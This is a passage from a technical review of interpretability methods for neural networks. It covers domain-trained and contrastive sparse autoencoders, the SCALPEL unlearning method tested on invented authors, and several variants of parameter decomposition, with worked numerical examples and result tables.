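A loss computed on medical text does not depend on what a latent does on other text. In medical questions, "culture" nearly always means growing bacteria from a sample. A latent for bacterial cultures and a latent for the word "culture" would fire on the same tokens there and produce the same loss, but the latent for the word would also fire on "culture" in an article about pop music. One latent on O'Neill and colleagues' list, the "lapse feature", responds to a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. It may or may not also respond to a lapsed subscription, since the loss on medical text would be the same either way.

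Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how further training an SAE on one domain affects its performance on other data. They trained an SAE for a Qwen model on general educational web pages, where it explained 71.9% of the variance with 50 active latents on average. They then continued training it on a billion tokens from one domain at a time.

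| Domain | Variance explained in the domain, before | After | Variance explained on general text, after | Active latents on general text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69.3% | 85.0% | 51.5% | 81 |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 83.7% | 44.8% | 95 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 66 |

The SAE improved greatly in each domain. On general text, more latents fired than before, but they reconstructed the activations much worse. A researcher who ablated one of these latents to study UN debates could easily disrupt how the model handles other text.

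To remedy this, Koriagin and colleagues leave the general SAE unchanged and train a small second SAE on its errors in the domain. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, of which about five are active at a time, and its output is added to the first SAE's reconstruction. For UN debates, this raised the variance explained to 77.4% and left performance on general text unchanged. For German text, which the general SAE handled poorly, it raised the variance explained from 55.9% to 73.3%.

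After long training, the second SAE's latents were mostly inactive on general text, although the loss did not require this. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the second SAE still reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. A researcher who stopped training as soon as the results in the domain looked good could miss this problem.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an SAE's latents may not fire on unfamiliar inputs while also becoming worse at detecting the concept in familiar ones. A useful test therefore has to measure firing on both the target and the background.

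Target examples can also share features unrelated to their subject. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained small SAEs only on prompts from three reasoning tests. A probe could identify the type of reasoning from the latents with 100% accuracy, but the researchers warn that it may have relied on the prompts' format. Questions averaged 22.6 words in one test and 9.6 in another. Background examples with the same format but different content would help to determine whether the probe detected the type of reasoning or only the format.

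### Contrasting target with background

The loss has to treat background data and narrow data differently. Simply adding background data to the training set would undo the benefit of narrow data, since the SAE would again use most of its latents for general concepts.

Statisticians had already developed methods of this kind, which *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) reviews. For example, a contrastive variational autoencoder has one encoder for variation that both groups share and another for variation found only in the target. It reconstructs background examples from the shared encoder's output alone, so training does not push the other encoder to learn features that help only with the background. *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses an objective that favours patterns active in the target and suppresses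 those active in the background. In data from cancer cell lines, this method recovered a well-known pattern of gene activity controlled by the protein p53.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, brought a similar division to SAEs. He wanted to find what a chess network represents about good plans. From one starting position he took a later position on the best line of play and another on a worse line. He divided the latents into common ones, *c*, and differentiating ones, *d*, and added this term to the SAE loss:

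contrast term = ‖*c*⁺ − *c*⁻‖₁ + ‖*d*⁺ ⊙ *d*⁻‖₁

The plus sign marks the better line and the minus sign the worse one. The first part of the term adds up the differences between the common latents' activations on the two lines. The second part multiplies each differentiating latent's activation on one line by its activation on the other and adds up the products. If the common latents' activations are (2, 1) on one line and (2, 0) on the other, and the differentiating latents' activations are (3, 0) and (1, 2), the term is 1 + 3 = 4. The term is zero when the common latents match exactly and no differentiating latent fires on both lines.

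Poupart found some latents that seemed to represent ideas such as a threat from a rook, but his checks gave little support for dividing the latents into differentiating and common ones. He trained probes to tell better lines from worse ones and reports F₁ scores of 0.566 from the differentiating latents and 0.537 from the common ones, though his text says the common latents did better. Both scores are low and close together.

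### How SCALPEL trains its latents

Zehavi and colleagues adapted this division to make language models forget specific people. Their method, SCALPEL, treats each person as a separate target, and the background is everything the model should still remember.

Zehavi and colleagues first reworded what the model had learned about each person. If every target example were a question in the same format, the format would be as consistent as the facts, and a latent could fire on either. To avoid this, they used a language model and 16 templates to turn the examples into short biographies, encyclopaedia-style passages, new questions and other forms. They also translated text into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates, titles and relationships had to stay the same. They reworded the background examples about other people too, so the rewording itself should be a poor clue to who is in the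 target.

They then ran all the text through the model and recorded the activations in its fourth-to-last layer. Before training the SAE, they rescaled the activations so that every neuron had the same average and spread.

The SAE has two encoders, each with its own block of latents, and one decoder that uses both blocks. The common block represents what target and background share, such as grammar or the general form of a biography. The target-specific block represents what is particular to each person. The loss is

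loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty + β₁ × common term + β₂ × contrast term

The contrast term uses a loss called InfoNCE. For each target token, the other tokens about the same person are positives and background tokens are negatives. Training should make the token's latents similar to those of the positives and different from those of the negatives. The method measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine similarity between their lists of latent activations, after multiplying each activation by the length of that latent's direction. This way, rescaling a latent does not change the result. The loss for one token is

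InfoNCE = −ln(*P*/(*P* + *N*))

where *P* is the sum of e^(similarity/τ) over the positives and *N* is the same sum over the negatives. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a token has one positive and two negatives, and τ is 0.5. If its similarity to all three is 0.9, the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If its similarity to both negatives falls to 0.1, *P* is 6.05, *N* is 2.44 and the loss is 0.34. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.24 when the similarity is 1 to the positive and 0 to both negatives.

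Latent activations are never negative, so two tokens have a similarity of 0 only if no latent fires on both. The lowest loss therefore requires latents that fire on the target but not on the background, which training on target data alone does not ensure. Zehavi and colleagues prove this requirement and show that the latents approach this arrangement as the loss approaches its minimum.

The proof assumes that the arrangement allows good reconstruction. With a single block of latents, it often would not, because a sentence about the target and a sentence about someone else may both need a latent for past tense. The common block lets such latents fire on both sentences without raising the contrast term.

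The researcher labels each target example with the person it is about, but does not have to specify what any latent should represent. Two targets are not negatives for each other, so they can share latents. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses InfoNCE, but its positives are activations from the same reasoning problem in any language, and its negatives come from other problems. This favours latents that stay the same across translations, but because there is no separate background data, the method does not train them to be inactive on ordinary text.

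### Choosing and subtracting latents

Even in the target-specific block, some latents are more selective than others. SCALPEL gives each latent *q* a selectivity score for each target:

*s*(*q*) = (mean activation on the target)/(mean activation on the background + ε)

The activations are again multiplied by the length of the latent's direction, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

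Suppose a latent's direction has length 2, and its activations on four target tokens are 3, 2, 0 and 3. Their mean is 2, and multiplying by the length gives 4. On the background, the latent fires with strength 1 on one token in ten, so its mean there is 0.1, and multiplying by the length gives 0.2. Its selectivity score is 4/0.2 = 20. Another latent, which responds to biographies in general, might average 6 on the target and 3 on the background. It is more active on the target than the first latent, but its score is only 6/3 = 2.

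For each target, SCALPEL selects every latent whose score is above a threshold, or the single best one if none is. While the model runs, the method subtracts the selected latents' contributions from the activation *h*:

*h*new = *h* − α × (sum of *z*ₖ*d*ₖ over the selected latents *k*)

Here *z*ₖ is a latent's activation, *d*ₖ is its direction converted back to the model's original scale, and α is the strength. The selected latents are the same for every input, but a latent that does not fire contributes nothing to the sum. The method edits the original activation because replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model even with no latents removed.

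With α = 1, the edit is an ordinary ablation. Zehavi and colleagues tried strengths of up to 32 when tuning the method. At α = 8, the edit would remove a latent's contribution and then add seven times as much in the opposite direction. Success at high strengths therefore shows that the direction can control the output, but gives less evidence of how much the model normally relies on it.

### Tests on invented authors

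Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors that they also used to measure the energy gap. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this data. The researchers trained three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) on all the authors, then tried to remove what each model had learned about some of them. The authors to remove were a random sample, so they resemble the rest in style and format, and the two groups' activations overlap heavily.

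The Qwen experiment compared the latents of three kinds of SAE on activations held out of training. The separation gap is the average similarity between two tokens about the same author, minus the average similarity between those tokens and the background.

| SAE | Separation gap | Mean selectivity of each author's top five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.01 | 1.9 |
| Contrastive, one block | 0.27 | 4.0 |
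| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.43 | 24.5 |

In the ordinary SAE, tokens about an author were no more similar to each other than to the background. The contrast term created a gap between these two similarities, and the second block widened it. Because the contrast term directly optimizes this gap, the result mainly confirms that training worked and carried over to new activations. It does not show that the latents contain the information the model stores about the authors.

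The forgetting tests are better evidence. In all three models, SCALPEL did much less damage to other abilities than the ordinary SAE and was competitive with Gradient Difference and RMU, two established methods that change a model's weights.

During tuning, Zehavi and colleagues measured success by a margin: the average probability of correct answers about authors the model should remember, minus that for authors it should forget. These are the best margins they found:

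| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE, one block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The one-block and two-block versions have nearly the same margin, even though the top latents of the two-block version were six times as selective on Qwen. Contrast with the background accounts for almost all of the improvement in the margin. The second block may still help in ways the margin doesn't capture, since the margin covers only questions about invented authors and not general text.

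The selectivity score predicts, on average, how useful a latent is. Zehavi and colleagues took the five highest-scoring latents for each of ten authors and subtracted them one at a time. For the same amount of forgetting, latents with higher scores generally did less damage to what the model should remember. Individual latents often broke this pattern, probably because the score does not depend on a latent's direction. Two equally selective latents can push the activation in directions that affect the output very differently.

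### A limit on disturbance to the background

Zehavi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the subtraction moves background activations. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so the average movement is at most α times the sum of the selected latents' mean activations on the background. If every selected latent has a score of at least *s*min, its mean on the background is at most its mean on the target divided by *s*min. Therefore

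average movement of background activations ≤ (α/*s*min) × (sum of the selected latents' means on the target)

If three latents have means of 4, 3 and 5 on the target and all score at least 20, the limit is 12/20 = 0.6 when α = 1 and 4.8 when α = 8. Selecting more latents also raises the limit. If no latent reaches the threshold and the method uses the best one instead, that latent's score must replace *s*min.

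The limit applies to an average, so it allows large disturbances to individual tokens. A latent with a mean of 0.2 on the background may fire at 0.2 on every token, or at 200 on one token in a thousand. The limit also applies to the distance an activation moves, and a short movement in a sensitive direction can change the model's output more than a long one elsewhere. The background is whatever text the researcher supplied, here the other authors and Wiki pages. Neither the training nor the proof gives any assurance that the latents will be inactive on other kinds of text, such as computer code.

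Zehavi and colleagues say that SCALPEL does not erase anything from the model. The weights still contain the information, which may be present in other layers and could return if someone switched off the subtraction or found a way around it. The researchers tested only small models and a single, tidy data set, and they expect a smaller advantage where the target has higher energy. Several authors in the data set shared latents, so making the model forget one could affect another whom it should remember. Adding another person to forget later requires retraining the SAE or applying a second subtraction on top of the first.

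## Splitting a network's weights automatically

An SAE splits activations, which are the results of a network's computation. It can show that a layer represents German, but not which weights produced that representation or how later weights use it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. As with an ordinary SAE, the researcher does not name any concepts in advance.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may store this fact together, so no single neuron or layer contains it. They argue that one pattern in the weights still implements the fact, and that removing this pattern should not affect the network's output on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

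Splitting weights also suits circular concepts such as the days of the week, where "three days later" is a rotation. Two simple pieces of a weight matrix can rotate every day correctly, while a dictionary of single directions would tend to need a separate entry for each day.

### Five subcomponents for two dimensions

The simple pieces are rank-one matrices, or subcomponents. Each has a direction *v* that it reads and a direction *u* that it writes. If a weight matrix *W* is the sum of several subcomponents, its effect on an input *x* is

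*Wx* = *u*₁(*v*₁·*x*) + *u*₂(*v*₂·*x*) + …

A subcomponent with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *u* = (0, 2) reads 5 from the input (3, 4) and writes (0, 10). A matrix can be split into such subcomponents in infinitely many ways, and there can be more subcomponents than rows or columns. Parameter decomposition searches for a split in which the network needs as few subcomponents as possible for each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested this on a toy network that squeezes five inputs into two dimensions and then rebuilds them:

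*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Few of the five inputs are present at once. The network learns to arrange the five columns of *W* like the corners of a pentagon. If the columns have length one, *W* could be:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second dimension | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Two subcomponents are enough to add up to this matrix, for example one for each row. But input 2 needs both of them to produce (0.31, 0.95). Inputs 3, 4 and 5 also need both, while input 1 needs only one. If the inputs occur one at a time and equally often, this split uses 1.8 subcomponents on average.

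The alternative is five subcomponents, one for each column. The second subcomponent reads only input 2 and writes (0.31, 0.95). When input 2 occurs alone, the other four read zero, so removing them changes nothing. The method selects this split because it uses only one subcomponent at a time. That choice depends on the data as well as the weights. If all five inputs always occurred together, this split would use all five subcomponents, and a split into two would use fewer. The network also uses the transpose of *W* to rebuild the inputs. Removing the unused columns there makes little difference either, because the trained network already outputs roughly zero for absent inputs.

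The researchers gave their method 20 subcomponents for this matrix. Five of them matched the five columns almost exactly, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

They then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, between the two steps. Five different directions pass through this matrix, but the method split it into only two subcomponents, both active on nearly every input. Five subcomponents, one for each direction, would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, because each would have to read and write its direction at full strength to pass on that direction alone. The method requires the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, which limits how finely it can divide them. An SAE has no such limit, which leaves room for feature splitting.

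### Causal importance and random masks

Finding a split like this requires identifying which components the network uses for each input. Braun and colleagues' original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated this from gradients. For each input, it calculated how strongly each component influenced the output, kept the *k* most influential, and trained those to reproduce the output without the rest. It worked on toy networks, but each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. Gradients also often predict the effect of removing a component poorly, and the researcher had to choose *k* in advance.

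A wrong *k* can give a wrong answer. One toy network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. The attribution-based method split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method, published in June 2025, found 50 subcomponents that always act together and so form one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the later result is right and attribute the earlier one to the choice of *k*. However, they had not known beforehand which result to expect, so even with a toy network, researchers do not always have a known answer to check against.

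The stochastic method replaces *k* and the gradients with a learned causal importance *g* for each subcomponent. In the toy networks, a very small network for each subcomponent predicts *g* from the amount that the subcomponent reads. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if *g* is 0.4, anything from 0.4 to 1. Training minimises

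loss = change in output + β₁ × (sum of *g*ᵖ) + β₂ × weight error

The change in output is the difference between the masked network's output and the original's. Minimizing this difference raises *g* for subcomponents whose ablation would change the output. The second term is a penalty that lowers *g* for the rest. Without it, the method could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and never ablate anything. The exponent *p* sets how the penalty grows with *g*, and the weight error measures how far the sum of the subcomponents is from the original matrix.

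If the mask were simply *g* itself, a decomposition could do well without describing the network at all. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes an extreme case. Each training input gets its own invented component, which produces the right output by itself and has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more component, whose importance is always 0, makes the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every output with one active component, but it is only a lookup table in which the importance function picks the right entry for each input.

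Random masks prevent this, as the identity matrix example shows. A false decomposition could have one full-strength subcomponent for each of the five directions, plus a remainder of −1.5 times the identity matrix to correct the sum. When the input is the first direction, only the first subcomponent gets an importance of 1. Keeping only that subcomponent gives the right output, and so does keeping everything. But keeping all five subcomponents without the remainder gives 2.5 times the right output, and keeping only the first subcomponent and the remainder gives −0.5 times the right output. Random masks produce mixtures like these, so the false decomposition has a high loss.

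### Adversarial masks

With thousands of subcomponents, random masks seldom come close to the worst possible mask. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents judged unimportant each push some output by 1, half of them up and half down. Under random masks the pushes mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 9 away from zero. A mask that keeps all the upward pushes and removes all the downward ones shifts the output by 500.

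The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for such masks. A second optimiser, the adversary, calculates how the error changes with each *r* and adjusts the *r* values within the range 0 to 1 to increase the error. It makes three adjustments per training step. The loss gives equal weight to the errors under these masks and under random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when they trained without the adversary's masks, an adversary could afterwards find masks that made the network's predictions worse than random guesses.

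However, they do not want complete robustness. In a network with superposition, parts that an input doesn't use still add a little interference, which normally cancels out. The 1,000 pushes in the example could be such interference, and an unrestricted adversary could use it to make a good decomposition fail. Masks that do damage across many texts point to a systematic fault, so in their tests the adversary has to use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts. They are not sure how much robustness is enough.

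The 2026 method also adds a penalty to separate unrelated tasks that share a subcomponent. Some subcomponents did one thing when they read a strongly positive amount and another when they read a strongly negative one. The importance penalty does not discourage this, because it is the same for one shared subcomponent used on 100 tokens as for two used on 50 tokens each. The new term multiplies each subcomponent's total use *s* in a batch by log₂(1 + *s*). It comes to about 666 for the shared subcomponent and 567 for the two separate ones, so splitting the tasks lowers the loss.

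### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 fired on each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model itself had used when it reached the same loss.

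| Masks | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| *g* used as the mask | 2.99 | 9% |

Keeping only the subcomponents that fire reduces accuracy more than random masks do, so the subcomponents marked as unimportant still contribute something when they are partly present. Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

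They compared the subcomponents with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. When both methods used their usual training, parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they also trained the transcoders on the model's final output, but those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. One set of transcoders, trained on the original model's activations, raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on the same kind of activations. When each transcoder received activations that contained the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. For parameter decomposition, the increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions. This is good evidence that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors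 rather than to copy what each layer does.

To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a component fires and one on which it doesn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, but only when the researchers ignored firings with an importance below 0.1. They justify this cutoff on the grounds that weak firings barely affect the predictions of the network being split (dropping them raises its loss from 2.94 to 2.95).

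The method also handles attention, where a single computation can be spread over several heads. In the model's second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both active on almost every token, together make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every head where it was moderate or strong. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of this computation.

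Because subcomponents are pieces of the real weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that fires on the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model completes emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the edit. LoRA trained on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

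### Pruning for one behaviour

Even a short prompt can involve hundreds of subcomponents, and most may have nothing to do with the word that a researcher wants to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prune the finished decomposition. They freeze the subcomponents, take the ones that fire on the prompt and fit new causal importances for that prompt alone, using

loss = −ln(probability of the chosen word) + β × (sum of *g*ᵖ)

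They calculate the probability under both random and adversarial masks. Subcomponents whose new importance falls to zero drop out.

One prompt was "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned for this word twice, once with random and adversarial masks and once using the importances directly as masks:

| Masks during pruning | Subcomponents left | Probability of "her", *g* as mask | Probability of "her", adversarial masks |
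|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through the attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Ablating one of the four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so this path matters. But the six are a very incomplete account of the prediction, because adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents can almost eliminate "her". Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which usually tests a circuit by removing everything else in a single fixed way.

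The larger set has its own bias, because its loss rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's own probability. Pruning can therefore discard subcomponents that favour other words, which helps to explain how the probability rises from 0.586 to 1. The method can instead preserve the model's full prediction at that position, which would suit a researcher who wants to know why the model did not give "her" a higher probability.

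A similar prompt about a prince left 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the princess prompt. Pruning with importances alone again left six. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

Pruning lets a researcher focus the analysis on a chosen behaviour, but only after the method has decomposed the whole model. It makes the result easier to read without reducing the compute needed to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for a subset of the data instead, as Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method does.

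### The cost of larger models

The full decomposition takes a lot of computation even for a small model. The importance function, previously a set of tiny networks, is now a single eight-layer transformer that reads the activations from all 24 matrices. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it on about 13 billion tokens took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the runs with masked weights.

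The method also needs careful tuning. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a new model usually requires new values for the importance penalty and for the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary. Deeper models may need more adversarial steps. A penalty that is too strong ruins the reconstruction, and one that is too weak leaves too many subcomponents active. Runs with different seeds also find subcomponents that are only partly alike.

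### Anchoring subcomponents in activations

*Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September 2026, reduces the cost by combining parameter decomposition with an SAE. In its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, an encoder reads the residual stream and produces a list of latent activations, with about 32 above zero on each token. Each latent has a partner among the subcomponents of a weight matrix, and the two are active on the same tokens. The loss is

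loss = ‖*r* − *r̂*‖² + ‖*Wx* − *ŷ*‖²

The first term is the usual SAE error, where *r* is now the residual stream and *r̂* is its reconstruction. In the second term, *ŷ* is the sum of the active subcomponents' outputs, which should match the matrix's output *Wx*. The method can therefore learn from one matrix at a time, without tracing every change through the later layers to the final prediction.

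The paper compared this method with a transcoder and with the adversarial method on one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model again had to find the odd one out, this time among five texts, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Model and matrix | Adversarial | Adversarial with local term | Transcoder | Activation-supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
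| Gemma 2 2B, middle MLP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B, middle attention layer | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In Gemma, the adversarial method's subcomponents performed at chance. They also fired on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the activation-supported method. The paper attributes the difference partly to the long path from an inner matrix to the final output. But giving the adversarial method the same local error term raised its score only from 0.20 to 0.25, so path length probably explains little of the difference.

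Deleting subcomponents from the weights gave a similar ranking. The researchers picked a latent from a separate SAE, removed the subcomponents that seemed to affect it most, and measured what share of the total change fell on that latent. In Qwen, the activation-supported method's share was 6.7 times as large as the share from removing random subcomponents, while the adversarial method did no better than random. Both shares were small, at 5.3% for the activation-supported method and 2.0% for the adversarial one, so even the better edits mostly changed other latents.

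These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bushnaq and colleagues, who found their subcomponents about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder latents. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, the adversarial method scored well below the transcoder in GPT-2 small. Several differences between the studies could have affected the results. Bushnaq and colleagues split every attention and MLP matrix of one model together and trained on about 13 billion tokens, while *Weights Read and Write Features* split one matrix per model and trained on 2 billion. It also used the same penalty weights for the adversarial method in all three models, although the importance penalty usually needs tuning.

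The evidence does not support some simpler explanations. Ignoring weak firings, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, left the scores in the two larger models near chance, and so did adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically during training. The comparison is therefore evidence that the adversarial method does not transfer easily to larger models, but it cannot show that size is the cause, because the type of matrix and its depth also changed between models.

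The activation-supported method also lacks some of the safeguards against false decompositions. Its subcomponents do not have to add up to the original weights, and its training does not test partial ablations. The researchers left both requirements out of the transcoder after finding that adding them generally lowered its scores. But a set of narrow, lookup-like subcomponents could also score well on the odd-one-out test, so a high score does not make these safeguards unnecessary.

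The paper's best evidence that the subcomponents reflect real computation comes from GPT-2 small, whose 72 attention and MLP matrices were split into 442,368 subcomponents. When the model completed sentences about Mary and John, the subcomponents matched several steps that earlier research had found. In one attention head, a query subcomponent fires on names and a key subcomponent fires on tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Some subcomponents were less specific than the computation seemed to require. For example, one fires on a token after any name, but the head needs the token after "John".

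## Splitting only the weights that process chosen inputs

A full decomposition covers everything a model does, but a researcher may only want to explain how it completes a few prompts. The simplest shortcut is to run the decomposition only on those prompts.

### Decomposing a model on two sentences

Christensen and Smith (2025) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, using the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They used the version of parameter decomposition with random masks and allowed 768 subcomponents for each matrix. Only 96 were active on the two sentences. This count understates what the model uses, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs, spreading its attention evenly over the tokens.

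With only two sentences of data, a decomposition can easily reproduce the network's output without showing how the network computes it. A few invented subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" straight to the output, while others that are never active cancel them in the sum. On a large data set, the invented subcomponents would spoil the predictions for other text, but here there is almost no other text to predict. Christensen and Smith often saw decompositions like this, with too many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere.

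To prevent it, they added two terms to the loss. Each term replaces a random subset of the matrices with their masked decompositions and keeps the original weights everywhere else. On steps where the last layer keeps its original weights, invented subcomponents there cannot help, so the earlier layers have to produce the inputs that the original last layer requires. The new terms had a coefficient of 10, compared with 0.1 for the older terms, which replace all the matrices at once or one at a time.

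The new terms dominated the part of the loss that compares outputs, so Vigouroux and Sharkey were not quite right when they later described this work as running "unmodified" parameter decomposition on isolated prompts. Their description may reflect a later change to the method, since Bushnaq and colleagues also train with random selections of matrices in their 2026 version.

In the first MLP layer, the two-sentence decomposition found two subcomponents that fired only on the basketball sentence, at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one that fired only at "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original matrix so that it no longer carried anything from a subcomponent's reading direction to its writing direction. This made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport, but left a set of 100 other facts largely unaffected. For basketball, the effect was largest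 when they made the edit for both the first name and the surname. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the one from sport to athlete.

### Arbitrary values where the prompts never go

A hundred short factual sentences are a limited check for side effects. There is reason to expect some, because the added terms use the same two sentences as the rest of the loss and so don't constrain what a subcomponent does on other text.

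In the toy network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, a subcomponent of the first matrix that reads *v* = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and writes *u* = (0.31, 0.95) handles input 2 correctly. If the data contain only input 2, then *v* = (7, 1, −4, 0, 2) works equally well, because the other four inputs are always zero. Subcomponents that never fire can make up the difference, so that the sum still equals the original matrix.

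Suppose a researcher removes this subcomponent from the network when only input 1 is present. The matrix should produce (1, 0), but the removal subtracts 7 × (0.31, 0.95) and leaves (−1.17, −6.65). The researcher might conclude that the subcomponent is essential for input 1, even though the 7 has no meaning.

When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran this experiment, the decomposition was accurate for input 2 and took arbitrary values for the other four. It also produced many subcomponents that never fired but had non-zero weights for those four inputs.

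### Two streams of data and a catch-all

Vigouroux and Sharkey's own method, targeted parameter decomposition, came out in July 2026. Alongside the target data, it uses background data sampled from the text on which the model was originally trained. It also gives each matrix a catch-all, which is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. A subcomponent has rank one, but the catch-all can have full rank, so it can hold any amount of computation. For an input *x*, the masked matrix produces

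*W*′*x* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x*) + *M*(*Wx* − Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x*))

where *m*ᵢ is the mask of subcomponent *i*, which lies between its causal importance *g*ᵢ and 1, and *M* is the mask of the catch-all. When every mask is 1, the subcomponents cancel out and *W*′*x* equals *Wx*, whatever the subcomponents are. Fewer subcomponents can therefore fit the target without having to add up to the whole matrix.

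The full method of Bushnaq and colleagues has a remainder of this kind too, but trains it to be small and allows the adversary to remove it on any input. The targeted method lets the remainder stay large and treats it differently on the two streams:

| | Target data | Background data |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all | Partly or wholly removed by an adversary | Always kept |
| Subcomponent masks | Random and adversarial, from *g* to 1 | Random, from *g* to 1 |
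| Relative weight of the penalty on *g* | 1 | 2 |

On target data, the adversary can set *M* to 0, which reduces the equation to

*W*′*x* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x*)

The subcomponents then have to reproduce the model's output by themselves. Suppose the target is CSS and the catch-all contains the computation that predicts "px" after a number. The adversary can delete that computation and ruin the prediction. Training therefore moves the computation into a subcomponent and raises that subcomponent's causal importance on CSS, which makes it fire there.

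On background data *M* is 1, and the equation becomes

*W*′*x* = *Wx* − Σᵢ (1 − *m*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x*)

This is the original network with part of each subcomponent removed, so every background batch tests whether removing subcomponents does any harm. A subcomponent with a stray 7 in its reading direction would fail this test whenever input 1 was present. Training could avoid the error by raising *g*, but that increases the penalty, while shrinking the 7 does not. Together, the removal test and the penalty keep subcomponents inactive on text where they aren't needed.

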